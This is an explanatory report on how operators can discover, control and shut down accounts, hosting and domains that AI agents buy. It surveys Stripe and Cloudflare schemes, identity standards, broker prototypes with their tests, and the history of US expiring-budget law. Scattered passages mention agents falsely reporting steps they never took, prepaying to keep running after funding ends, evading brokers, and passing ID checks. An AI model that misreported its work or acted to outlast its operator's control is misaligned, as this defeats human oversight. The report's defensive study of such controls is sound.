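Under Stripe's (2026) developer terms, the provider's customer is the individual who uses the tool. If an employee signs in with a personal Stripe login, the provider may treat the employee as its customer even though the company's card pays. Mestci (2026) likewise writes in *Stripe*, a post for the hosting company Render, that the account belongs to the developer, not Stripe.

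The operator can still stop a service through Stripe's tool. The "projects remove" command deletes the server, database or other resource at the provider, however many months remain on the plan, and Stripe warns that the deletion is irreversible. The "projects env remove" command only takes the resource off a list of credentials and leaves it running.

Even the right command leaves copies of the old credentials in the agent's files. The operator can have the provider issue new keys, but Stripe's tool saves them in the same store, so it makes sense to block the agent's access to the Stripe login before requesting them.

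Removing a service doesn't end the link between the operator's Stripe account and the provider. Stripe says the link lasts until the user explicitly removes it, so cancelling the card doesn't end it either. An agent that still has access to the Stripe login could use the link again once the operator adds a new card. Stripe's command reference lists a command for creating a link but none for removing one, so the operator may have to remove the link in the provider's own settings.

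Stripe can also drop a provider from the scheme at any time, which may leave users unable to manage that provider's services through Stripe's tool. An operator whose email address is on the account can still sign in at the provider.

### Four kinds of account

Agents can open accounts in other ways, and the operator's position varies a great deal between them.

| Account | Who can log in | Who can recover access | Who can close it | How the operator can discover it |
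|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the operator's name | The operator, and the agent with its token | The operator, by email | The operator | The provider's emails, Stripe's records or a card statement |
| Under a company's cloud organisation | Anyone the company's administrators allow | The administrators | The administrators | The organisation's list of accounts and its bill |
| In an intermediary's name | The intermediary, and sometimes the operator through it | The intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary's dashboard or invoice |
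| With an email address only the agent controls | The agent | The agent, or whoever runs its mailbox | The agent or the provider | A card charge, if there is one |

**An account in the operator's name** is only as secure as the operator's mailbox. Some operators give an agent access to their email so it can confirm sign-ups. That agent could also reset the account's password, or delete a welcome message before the operator sees it.

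**A cloud organisation** is a group of accounts that one company manages and pays for together. When InfoQ covered the Cloudflare launch in May 2026, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud still required a human to open an account. But a company that already has an AWS organisation can let software create member accounts inside it. The company's administrators can enter those accounts, change their main email addresses and close them. They can also block actions such as buying reservations or leaving the organisation.

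This is the strongest of the four arrangements for an operator, but it covers only one cloud. It also works less smoothly for an account that joined the organisation later, because administrators don't automatically get access to it.

**An intermediary** can make a service easy to cancel or hard to access. InfoQ quotes a commenter who recalled that Fly.io, a hosting company, used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry, which monitors software errors. Customers could access those accounts only through Fly.io and could not transfer them. If an agent opened such an account, the operator could ask Fly.io to close it but could not log in to Sentry to confirm the closure.

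Cloudflare lets any platform with signed-in users fill the same role as Stripe. The platform makes one request, and Cloudflare creates an account for the user and gives the platform a token for it. The user owns the account, but the platform can also act on it. To cut off the agent's access, an operator has to revoke the platform's token as well as any the agent holds.

**An agent with its own mailbox** can receive the confirmation links and password resets that most websites send. In *Show HN*, Haakam, Michael and Adi describe an experiment by their company, AgentMail, in which an agent signs itself up for an inbox that a human can claim with a one-time code. In *Agents can sign up for Composio*, Tarak (2026) announced that agents can open their own accounts at Composio, whose software connects agents to other services. He calls the accounts "Anonymous, full-featured, claimable by you later".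 The human may not know that such an account exists.

Control of the mailbox matters more than control of the card. An operator can give the agent an email address at the operator's own domain and have all its mail copied to a person. The operator could then find messages from most sign-ups later and reset the passwords. This doesn't help with sites that let an agent register without an email address.

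### Accounts that expire unless a human claims them

Some providers let an agent start alone but require a human to take over the account. Cloudflare introduced temporary accounts of this kind in June 2026. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) explains that an agent working in the background has nobody to click through a sign-up page, so it gets stuck and "may choose to deploy elsewhere". With a temporary account, it can put a site online at once and give a human a link to claim the account.

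Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* sets a 60-minute limit for a human to sign in and finish claiming the account. If they don't, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it. Edge Network, another hosting provider, allows about seven days, but the agent cannot spend money or create anything real until a human claims the account.

Neither provider sells long plans to unclaimed accounts, but a host that did could apply the same rule. If the agent bought its annual plan at 10:20 and the host allowed 60 minutes for a claim, the site would go offline at 11:20 unless somebody claimed it, even though the agent had paid for a year. This is the only arrangement here that protects an operator who never learns of the account, because the service stops when nobody acts. It would also delete work that an operator wanted but was too busy to claim, so a week seems a better limit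 than an hour for anything the agent has paid for.

Claiming an account shows only that the claimant had the link. Cloudflare warns that anyone with the link can take ownership of the account, and the agent is the first to have it. Pulumi, which sells tools for managing cloud servers, uses a single-use claim token, but this doesn't identify the claimant either. At Edge Network, the agent nominates the human by email. The provider would need to check the claimant against a source the agent cannot influence, such as the login the operator used to start the agent.

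### Domain names

A domain's registrant is the person or organisation that holds the name. The registrant may differ from the customer whose registrar account manages the domain, and from whoever paid. Under ICANN's rules for generic domains, an organisation named in the registration counts as the registrant, and any individual named is only its contact. If the agent leaves the organisation field blank and enters an employee's name, the employee is the registrant.

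If an agent opens a registrar account with its own mailbox but enters the operator's company as the registrant, the company can't sign in. It can still prove its identity with company documents, which a registrar will trust more than a card statement. If the agent instead uses the operator's account and invents a registrant, the operator can switch the domain off immediately but should also correct the registrant details.

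Cloudflare's launch announcement covers the purchase of a domain but not whose details go into the registration, so an operator should check the registration after the agent buys one. Public records may not show the registrant, because registrars usually hide the details of individuals. For the same reason, an operator cannot reliably search those records for every domain in its name.

Correcting the registrant record may require access to the agent's mailbox, because ICANN's transfer policy normally has the registrar ask both the old and the new registrant to confirm a change of name, organisation or email address. The change can also block a transfer to another registrar for 60 days, and a registrar can refuse to transfer a new domain during its first 60 days. In 2025 an ICANN working group recommended cutting the block on new domains to 30 days and removing the block after a change of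 registrant, so an operator should check which rules its registrar applies.

These transfer locks mostly help the operator, because they keep the agent from moving the domain to a company where the operator has no account. They don't delay a shutdown, since anyone with the login can still change where the domain points. The ordinary transfer lock has no fixed end date, and anyone with the login can usually turn it off. Some registries sell a stronger lock that a person has to release through a separate channel.

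### Four rules and an operator who doesn't know

Four rules could make agents' accounts easier to close:

- The operator must be the account holder of record.
- Each account must have a recovery channel, such as a second email address, that the agent cannot use or change.
- Someone must keep an inventory of every account the agent opens.
- When the operator ends an authorisation, every service opened under it must close.

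Any of these would help an operator who knows about an account, but an account the operator has never heard of is a harder test. Suppose that while the operator is away for two weeks, the agent buys a domain through Stripe Projects. Using its own mailbox, it then buys a $120 hosting plan by card from a company outside the scheme and publishes a page on a free host.

| Rule | Domain through Stripe Projects | Hosting plan, agent's mailbox | Free page, agent's mailbox |
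|---|---|---|---|
| Operator is the account holder | Met, and the provider's emails go to the operator | Works only if the host refuses other sign-ups | Works only if the host refuses other sign-ups |
| Separate recovery channel | Reveals the account if the provider also sends notices there | Works only if the host demands one | Works only if the host demands one |
| Inventory | Stripe has a record | The card statement names the host | Nothing, unless the agent reports it |
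| Closure under one authorisation | Possible if Stripe passes on the instruction | Missed | Missed |

The first two rules depend on the provider to enforce them. An operator can instruct its agent to use the right email address, but an agent that makes a mistake or ignores the instruction will still get an account unless the provider refuses it. Chatterjee and colleagues' remark about agents going elsewhere suggests that providers have a commercial reason not to refuse.

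An inventory is easier to start now, and it should come from somebody other than the agent. In the SurvAIval tests, some agents claimed to have taken steps that their logs showed they never took. Stripe's tool can list all the projects on a Stripe account, but the command that shows linked services covers only the current project, according to Stripe's support page, so an operator with ten projects has to check each one. Mestci describes another connection that lets providers report changes a customer makes on the providers' own websites.

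Stripe's records can still miss later purchases. Stripe's agreement with providers (2026) requires them to use its payment system for the first sale but not for later billing or upgrades. If an agent starts on a monthly plan and later switches to an annual one on the provider's own site, the larger charge may not appear in Stripe's spending report. The operator should compare that report with its card statements and look for any seller missing from the inventory. This check will not find free accounts or purchases made from a leftover balance.

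The fourth rule would help most, because the operator wouldn't have to find each account. No existing scheme appears to provide it in full, but the Stripe agreement includes parts of it. The agreement covers instructions to suspend or remove a customer's access, so Stripe could in principle send that instruction to every provider in a project. It also forbids providers from using a revoked payment token, though this only stops the next charge.

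Closing everything at once is risky because Stripe's remove command is permanent, and a thief with the operator's login could use a version that removed every service to destroy a business. A safer design would suspend the services immediately and delete them after perhaps 14 days, with a message to the separate recovery address. The operator should also give each project its own authorisation, so that ending an experiment doesn't take a client's shop offline.

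### Identity standards for agents

Large companies already close many accounts at once when an employee leaves, using SCIM, a protocol that creates, updates and removes a person's accounts across applications. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends doing the same for agents. A draft extension to SCIM would give each agent its own record, with named owners. The paper argues that a company should delete a retired agent's identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system, because revoking the agent's current credentials is not enough.

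The approach suits accounts that the company set up centrally. An agent that signs up at an unfamiliar host creates an account outside the system, so deletion messages won't reach that account. South acknowledges that current methods work well within one organisation but have large gaps between organisations. The paper also criticises open registration, where any program can enrol with a service, because it leaves no trail to an accountable person.

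WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) introduces a protocol in which these unfamiliar services each publish a text file that tells agents how to register. In the stricter version, the platform that runs the agent signs a statement naming the user, and the service opens an account for that user. The platform keeps a list of the services its agents have joined and can send each one a revocation notice. That list would be a good inventory of the agents' accounts because the agents don't write it.

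Services can let an agent start anonymously with limited permissions and have a human confirm the account later with a six-digit code. A revocation notice, modelled on a logout message, cancels the agent's access. A website that is already online doesn't need anyone to be logged in, so it would stay up until its plan ended.

Several internet drafts, all proposals by individuals, address related problems. *The Agent Enrollment Protocol* (Kavian, 2026) would let agents enrol with services, revoke their own session credentials and check whether an enrolment is still active. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) would tie each agent's identity to a piece of hardware, partly to prevent one party from posing as thousands of agents.

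Unlike the ownership rules, the proposal in *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) would let an agent with no person or organisation behind it register itself and become eligible for payment. If a host accepted such an agent as its customer, nobody else could instruct the host to close the account.

### Should cloud providers check who their customers are?

Banks have to identify their customers, but US cloud providers have no general duty to do so. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require them to identify foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run an identification programme and report certain transactions that could help a foreign customer train a large AI model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), from the AI policy database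 AGORA, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

By December 2026, the government still did not seem to require cloud providers to screen their customers. On 8 December, The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was renewing his call for such a requirement. He wants providers to screen customers who develop AI on their servers and to report suspicious behaviour.

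A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued it to stop foreign companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their advanced chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rule does not affect a $120 hosting plan. It gives data centres a reason to check where their large customers are based, but not whether an agent opened an account.

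Some providers check identities voluntarily. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for government identification and, in some cases, a selfie. Such checks could help an operator learn about an account, because an agent would find it hard to supply a selfie without asking for one, and the verified name could later support a request to close the account. But RepliBench tests agents' ability to pass such checks, so they may not stop a capable agent.

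Cost is the main objection from industry. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, calls the 2024 proposal "potentially burdensome" and points out that it would extend to companies that deliver web content or look up domain names. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes that it would cover free and trial services too. A host earning $10 a month from a customer can't afford much checking, and a free host earns nothing to pay for it. But free and cheap accounts are the ones an operator is most likely to overlook.

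The other objection is privacy. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that compulsory identity checks create stores of personal data that attract thieves. The article opens with the theft of data on about 1.2 million people from a company serving Belgian recycling centres. If every small host had to keep copies of its customers' passports, many would probably protect them badly.

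When an operator wants to close an account, the host needs to know whose instructions to follow. An email address that a trusted company has vouched for is usually enough, so the host doesn't need a passport. Stripe already supplies such an address to Cloudflare, and Stripe's terms allow it to verify a user's identity itself, so the host would have no documents to store. Governments could then reserve document checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

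## Formal models and prototypes: controlling the resource after it is bought

An operator who is the account holder of record can close the account, but until then an agent with the password or an access key can keep using what it bought. Zhu and Wang's design keeps the key away from the agent. A program called a broker receives whatever the provider delivers, then decides whether the agent may use it.

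### What a valid payment leaves open

Zhu and Wang give three examples of purchases that pass every payment check but still give an agent more than its operator allowed. An agent allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine pays the right price and gets a valid receipt, but the machine comes with administrator rights and access to outside networks. An agent allowed one free account opens four under different names, which costs nothing and so never reaches a spending limit. When a provider refunds a purchase without disabling the login, the agent gets its budget back and can buy another login while the old one still works.

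A check on the payment alone can't detect whether the machine has administrator rights. Two orders can have the same price, seller, mandate and receipt, even though one produces the read-only machine and the other produces the machine with administrator rights. A checker that uses only those records must treat both orders the same way, so it either approves the dangerous machine or blocks the harmless one. A more detailed mandate, such as one with AP2's limits, doesn't help if the provider delivers something different from what the order describes.

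Checking each purchase separately isn't enough, because two purchases could each be acceptable but together break an operator's rule. For example, an operator might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the web, but not both.

### From proposal to activation

The design divides a purchase into six steps. For the $120 hosting plan, they would work like this:

1. Propose: the agent asks for a year of hosting, and the broker checks the request against the operator's grant, a signed statement of what the agent may acquire and until when.
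2. Reserve: the broker sets aside $120.
3. Dispatch: the broker records the order and sends it to the host with a fixed reference, so that a retry counts as the same order.
4. Quarantine: the host creates the account and sends the login to the broker, which locks it away.
5. Resolve: the broker asks the host what the account can actually do. If a detail is missing, it assumes the most the account could allow, or stops if it has no reliable upper limit.
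6. Activate: the broker checks the account, along with everything else the agent already has, against the grant. If the result is acceptable, it gives the agent a handle.

A handle is a reference that works only through the broker. To upload a page, the agent sends the page and the handle, and the broker checks the request again before using the real login. The agent never sees the login, so it can't copy the login into a file or pass it to another program.

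Simpler brokers already exist for logins the operator supplies. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for AI agents in healthcare, where a separate program beside each agent adds the secret key to outgoing requests. An audit of those agents had found keys in several settings files, some readable by any user of the machine. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype that does the same for web requests and remote logins to servers. A hijacked agent can still misuse such a broker while it has access, but it has no key to keep afterwards.

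### What the proofs cover

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, most of which bear on prepaid services. Payment and delivery alone never make a purchase usable. Neither splitting a purchase among several orders, accounts or helper agents nor issuing a new grant under the same policy gets around a limit. The property covering new grants closes the loophole Dakota found in its mandates, where a replacement mandate started with a fresh budget. When a grant expires or the operator withdraws it, every handle that depends on it stops working.

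The property about refunds follows from keeping separate records of payment, delivery and access.

| Situation | Payment | Delivery | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker refuses to activate the plan | Paid | Delivered | None |
| The host refunds the plan but leaves the login working | Refunded | Delivered | Active |
| The grant expires during the paid year | Paid | Delivered | Withdrawn |

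A refund changes only the payment record. If the agent is allowed only one login, the refunded login still counts toward that limit, and any new login stays in quarantine. The operator can make room for the new login by withdrawing the agent's access to the old one through the broker, or by getting proof from the provider that nobody can use the old one. The agent's statement that it deleted the old login does not count as proof.

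The proofs depend on eleven assumptions, the most important being that every purchase and every use passes through the broker. An agent bypasses the broker if it types a card number into a web page, or if its host emails the password straight to the agent's mailbox. Zhu and Wang exclude agents' general command-line and direct network access from the guarantee in the version they tested. Many coding agents have both, so an operator would have to block those routes before relying on the broker.

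The provider must also confirm which order a delivery belongs to, report reliably what the account can do, and tell the broker, when asked, whether an interrupted order went through. The broker needs to recognise when different account names belong to the same customer, or it cannot enforce a limit of one account. A large cloud provider could probably meet most of these conditions, but a small host with only a sign-up page probably could not.

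### What the tests show

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 traces (recorded sequences of steps). Paid services, API quotas, computing, credentials and child agents each had four harmless and eight unsafe traces. The system accepted all 20 harmless traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten when the agent tried to use the resource. A separately written checker gave the same result for every trace and detected all 89 records that the researchers had tampered with.

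Six simpler checks, including one based only on the amount, accepted all 60 traces. Zhu and Wang built the traces to pass those checks, so the result illustrates their argument about payment records but does not measure how often real payment systems fail.

Another test used Docker containers, which are isolated environments for running programs on one computer. It ran nine cases through parts of each of two command-line agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, or 18 in total. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. In twelve cases the broker had already created a container, but it kept the container off until it had checked the settings. Two of the unsafe cases involved reusing a permission after one legitimate start, and the broker blocked the second start.

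That test shows that a broker can withhold a new resource until the broker has inspected it, but no language model chose the actions and the containers had no network connection. A rented server with a public address and an agent looking for a way out would be a much harder test.

Zhu and Wang also checked whether public documents supply the information the broker needs. They looked for 39 fields in each of 32 items from AP2, three other agent protocols and the RepliBench benchmark. In 1,230 of the 1,248 pairs of item and field, the item did not provide the field. No item was sufficient alone, and even combining all the items for one kind of resource left gaps. They chose the 39 fields themselves, and a payment protocol has no particular reason to describe a server's administrator rights. Still, the audit suggests that an operator could not build this broker from today's payment records and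 would need a separate connection to each provider.

Tests by a system's own designers can show that the software follows its rules in the cases they thought of, but not that they thought of every case. The 40 traces were selected rather than randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Better evidence would come from outsiders trying to break the broker, preferably with real accounts at several hosts. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the rule checks for a complete trace took a median of about two milliseconds, excluding network and provider time.

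### A year of hosting behind a broker

Suppose the operator's grant and the card both expire at 11:00. The agent buys the annual plan at 10:20 and uploads the site through its handle. At 11:00 the handle stops working, so the agent can no longer change the site. But the site stays up for the rest of the paid year, as it does when the operator cancels only the card.

The operator is still much better off than if the agent had opened the account with its own mailbox. The broker has the login, so the operator can delete the site immediately, and the broker's records include the account even if it was free.

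The broker could also detect a wrong end date from a seller, provided the host reports the actual date. If the checkout listed 31 days but the account runs for a year, the broker would find the mismatch at the resolve step and could keep the plan in quarantine while the operator asks for a refund. The payment would already have gone through, so enforcing a maximum term at payment is still useful.

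### Software that is already running

Withdrawing the handle does not stop a program that the agent has already started on the server. If that program is the agent itself, it can continue without the broker, using the server's own internet connection and any keys stored there. For cloud servers, Zhu and Wang suggest either creating the machine without a network route or putting it behind a gateway. Closing the gateway would take the site offline and cut the agent off from the internet, including any outside language model, though the program might keep using the processor. This arrangement would rarely be possible on ordinary shared hosting, which gives a site a public address as soon as it is set up.

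*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines work that is already under way when permission ends. In the test, a worker process schedules an action before the operator tries to stop it. In two runs, the worker acknowledged a cancellation request but the action still went through. It also went through in a third run, where the system retired the grant but did not block the action at the point where it would take effect. The system stopped the action in both runs that combined retiring the grant with a block at that point. All 17 cases turned out as the researchers had predicted, though the test again did not involve a real provider.

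For a rented server, the host or a gateway would have to supply the block. The method then gives one of three verdicts: the old permission can have no further effect, it still can, or nobody can tell. Zhu and Wang prove that the last verdict is sometimes unavoidable. If a provider neither shows what is still running nor offers a way to block it, no checker can distinguish an idle account from one with a job scheduled for next month. An operator should not take silence from such a host as confirmation that the permission has no further effect. Under the first verdict, work that another valid grant supports may continue, so an operator could end an experiment without stopping a client's shop on the same server.

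*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the same problem in Kafka, a widely used system that passes messages between programs. After every server in the test had applied a revocation, a request approved earlier could still write data. Santos-Grueiro's first model missed this because it ended when the servers applied the revocation, before the data was written. A fix that waited for earlier requests to finish solved the problem in a test installation. The proofs about handles have a similar limit. If the last action the broker controls is starting a server, they guarantee nothing about what the server does next.

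It may also help to tell the agent that its permission has ended. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models instructions that included the authorisation rule. Timely notice of a change prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three models and a smaller share by the other two. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. An operator who withdraws a budget should also notify the agent, but shouldn't rely on the notice to stop an agent that may want to keep running.

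### Leases

Under a lease, access ends unless somebody renews it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies leases to an agent's extra permissions, for example 60 minutes to read a resource and 20 minutes to change it. The issuer withdraws the permission when the lease expires, whether or not the agent cooperates. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a related system for coding agents, which withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it ends. The system refused all ten later attempts to use an old permission, while an otherwise identical system without withdrawal allowed all ten. Both designs control the agent's access but leave the resource running.

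The closest design to a lease on a paid resource is the protocol in *LAP* (2026), which lets agents reserve scientific instruments in laboratories for a limited time, with an optional cap on the total cost. If the agent doesn't renew in time, the instrument becomes available to others. This frees instruments reserved by agents that have crashed, but a working agent can renew its own lease. An operator who wanted to be able to stop a service would need to control renewals.

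Terminating a resource can require a separate permission. The AWS broker in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) issues a five-minute permission for a single server, and only if that server has no active traffic. This protects a working website from an agent's mistake, but it would also hinder an operator trying to shut down a busy site, who would first have to redirect visitors or have a way to override the condition.

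None of these prototypes puts a lease on a year of hosting bought from an ordinary provider. A host could offer one by charging $120 for the year but running the site only while the operator confirms every seven days that it is still wanted. If the operator stopped confirming, the site would run for at most another week instead of nearly a year, and the operator would still get the annual discount. As with closing accounts, the host should suspend the site before deleting it, in case the operator only forgot to confirm. The lease would not entitle the operator to a refund for the unused months.

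## Experience with expiring public budgets

Most of the controls proposed for agents have no record of use, but governments have long tried to stop a similar kind of spending. The US Congress gives many federal agencies money for a single fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. An agency loses any money it hasn't committed by then, so in September it has a reason to buy things that will last into the next year. Congress restricts when an agency may pay, which year's needs the money may serve and how long a service contract may run.

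### The ban on paying in advance

*31 U.S.C. § 3324*, as reproduced by Civic Source, limits payments on government contracts. A payment "may not be more than the value of the service already provided", and the same applies to goods. An agency can agree to a year of hosting at $10 a month, but it normally can't prepay the full $120.

PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §3324*, a guide to the statute, lists publications and Army messages as things an agency head may pay for in advance. Other laws add to this list. The Department of Veterans Affairs' rule, *832.404 Exclusions*, allows advance payment for newspaper and magazine subscriptions, staff training, and services or supplies from another government agency.

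Software can be hard to place in these categories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) once offered to prepay for parts of a Microsoft support package, including a newsletter and an online database, as subscriptions to publications. It asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, about the package's telephone support.

Federal News Network's *Blame the lawyers if your agency is paying 10%-to-25% more* (2023) describes a similar dispute over cloud software. Lawyers at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, treated it as a service that agencies could not prepay, so agencies were paying 10% to 20% more for their subscriptions. Resellers objected that an annual licence for office software is a familiar product with little risk of non-delivery. Congress passed the original law against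 prepayment in 1823 because of that risk, and the law limits how long a service can outlast its funding only as a side effect.

### This year's money for this year's needs

The bona fide needs rule allows one year's money to be spent only on the genuine needs of that year. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004) quotes a Treasury official who warned in 1901 against buying unneeded articles "merely in order to use up such an appropriation". A standard example of a violation is ordering petrol three days before the year ends, for monthly delivery throughout the next year.

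For services, the rule depends on whether the work can be divided. A continuing service such as maintenance is "severable" because each month of it is useful by itself. Hosting is presumably severable too. According to GAO's *Severable Services Contracts*, an agency must normally pay for a severable service with money from the year it receives the service. A contract that runs into the next year on this year's money therefore breaks the rule unless a statute allows it.

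### The twelve-month limit

Statutes allow some contracts of up to a year to run from one fiscal year into the next. Wifcon's *Bona Fide Needs Rule*, a web page that reproduces GAO's guidance, explains that an agency may charge the full cost of such a contract to the first year's money. A separate law gives the armed forces the same authority.

Suppose that on 28 September a civilian agency wants to spend the last of a budget that expires two days later. The table shows how the rules would apply.

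| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| A year of hosting from 29 September, billed monthly | Allowed under the one-year exception |
| The same plan, paid in full at the start | The agency may sign the contract but normally may not prepay |
| A year of hosting from 1 October | Not allowed, because all of the service falls in the next fiscal year |
| Two years of hosting from 29 September | Requires separate authority for multiyear contracts |

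The first order gives the agency almost a year of service after its money expires, but the third fails because it starts two days later. The National Labor Relations Board made the same mistake as in the third order when it used fiscal year 2005 money for a year of service starting on 1 October 2005. It blamed a clerical error and proposed moving the start one day earlier, but GAO still found a violation, according to Wifcon.

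Twelve months is the usual limit for continuing services, but GAO concluded that another statute lets agencies use one year's money for up to five years of services.

GAO reviewed a twelve-month Air Force maintenance contract that was funded for only the first four months. The contract was lawful because a clause made the remaining months depend on funds becoming available. An agent's annual contract could include a similar clause, so that the operator would owe nothing for later months if it withdrew the budget. The provider would probably charge more for taking that risk.

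### The last week of September

These rules have not prevented a rush to spend at the end of the year. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, or 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

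Their explanation starts with uncertainty. In the simplest version of the model, an agency divides a budget *B* between two halves of the year, spending *x*₁ and *x*₂. It chooses *x*₁ to maximise

α₁*v*(*x*₁) + E[α₂*v*(*x*₂)], with *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *B*.

Here *v* is the value of spending, which rises more slowly as the agency spends more, and α measures how pressing its needs are in each half. The agency doesn't know α₂ in advance, so it holds some money in reserve. If its needs are low in the second half, it spends the reserve anyway because it can't keep the money. Some of that spending is then worth less than it costs society.

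The surge varied greatly by type of purchase.

| Purchase | Share of annual spending in the last week |
|---|---|
| Construction of buildings and other structures | 28.6% |
| Computer equipment | 14.9% |
| Professional and administrative support | 9.9% |
| Medical services | 1.7% |
| Fuels and lubricants | 0.7% |

Liebman and Mahoney attribute the low figure for fuel to the bona fide needs rule, since stocking up for the next year would be an obvious violation. Agencies have more freedom over when to build or replace equipment. The comparison suggests that a clear rule can work, but that agencies may shift spending to whatever the rule allows. However, the rule may not be the only reason for the low figure, because agencies also use fuel fairly steadily and have less reason to buy it in a rush.

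A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the researchers that he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, asking whether he could use the remaining three hours. Small contracts on the last day of the fiscal year made up a 75% larger share of annual spending in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern, but the regression in the 2017 appendix is too imprecise to rule out chance.

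### Lower ratings for year-end projects

To find out whether agencies spent this money badly, Liebman and Mahoney used government ratings of 686 large technology projects, which together had $130 billion in planned spending. Each project had a score from 0 to 10 based on its cost, timeliness and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. They compared projects that began in the last week of a fiscal year with all the others, in some versions adjusting for agency, year and project type.

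Last-week projects had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score. Weighted by spending, 48.7% of last-week projects scored in the bottom two of five bands, compared with 8.6% of the others. When each project counts equally, the figures were 10.6% and 5.7%. A few large failures account for much of the gap in the spending-weighted figures.

*Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, states that 25.79% of last-week projects were in the lowest band, against 3.04% of the rest. But those percentages are shares of spending, and the shares by number of projects were 8.5% and 2.9%.

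Liebman and Mahoney also tested other explanations. The gap stayed about the same size when they compared projects from the same contracting office, although the spending-weighted estimate was imprecise. It should have disappeared if the cause was poor managers finishing their contracts late. The gap was also similar for newer and longer-serving information officers. It should have been larger for the longer-serving ones if officers marked down projects because they remembered the September rush. However, nearly all of the effect came from the officers' assessments, and the cost and schedule ratings showed no significant difference.

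The study measures project quality, so it cannot show how many agencies bought services they later didn't need. It also doesn't compare agencies with and without the term rules. It does show that a deadline can lead to poor purchases even when the buyer has no wish to outlast its budget. An agent told to use its money by Friday could likewise buy an annual plan because of the deadline, rather than to get the discount or stay online.

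### Letting agencies keep unspent money

Since 1992, the Department of Justice has been able to move some unspent money into a fund for technology and related projects, which allows a comparison with other agencies. The department spent 3.4% of its technology money in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. For other purchases, which the fund mostly didn't cover, the shares were 9.3% and 8.5%. The department's last-week share was therefore 8.7 percentage points lower than other agencies' for technology and 0.8 points higher for other purchases, a difference of 9.5 points.

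There is much less evidence that carry-over improved quality, because only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week. That project had the department's highest score.

Liebman and Mahoney then used their model to estimate that, with full carry-over, Congress could cut an agency's budget by about 13% without reducing the value of what it bought. A grace period of a few months would help nearly as much. The appendix to the published version, *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), estimates that one extra month would provide 41% of the gain from full carry-over, and four months 90%. These figures come from simulations that assume agencies aren't already carrying money over in other ways.

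Carry-over works only if the agency expects to benefit from it. If Congress cuts the next budget by whatever is left over, the agency gains nothing by saving. An operator could easily make the same mistake by topping up an agent's account to a fixed balance each month. Suppose the agent has $300 a month and $120 is unspent on the last day. If the operator tops the account up to $300, the agent loses nothing by spending the $120 on a year of hosting. If the operator adds $300 regardless of the balance, the agent starts the next month with $420 if it saves the $120 and $300 if it buys the hosting.

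An operator that can withdraw everything at any time cannot fully promise that the agent will keep its savings. A partial promise may still help, since in the model a 25% chance of keeping the money gives more than half of the full benefit. But carry-over does little to discourage prepaying by an agent that expects to lose its funding and wants to keep running, and the larger balance could buy it a longer contract. An operator could cap carry-over, much as the Justice Department's authority is capped at 4% of annual revenue and Canada lets its agencies carry over up to 5% of their budgets.

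### Parked money

Some agencies without permission to carry money over found a way to do it anyway. GAO's *Expired Funds and Interagency Agreements between GovWorks and the Department of Defense* (2007) examines four purchases made through GovWorks, an office of the Interior Department that bought goods and services for other agencies for a 4% fee. The method, known as parking, worked like this:

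1. Before its money expired, the Defense Department sent it to GovWorks with a vague order, such as "equipment through the Pentagon IT Store".
2. Defense recorded the money as committed, so it appeared to have met the deadline.
3. GovWorks held the money after it had expired.
4. Months or years later, Defense told GovWorks what it actually wanted, and GovWorks signed a contract with a supplier.

The Army transferred $3,600 on 29 September 2000, the day before the fiscal year ended, but GovWorks did not assign it to a computer contract until January 2005. Defense also sent about $40,000 for a particular model of printer, and GovWorks bought different printers almost 17 months later. GAO ruled that the vague orders had never legally committed the money. It found the printer order specific enough, but the delay unreasonable for something GovWorks could have bought quickly.

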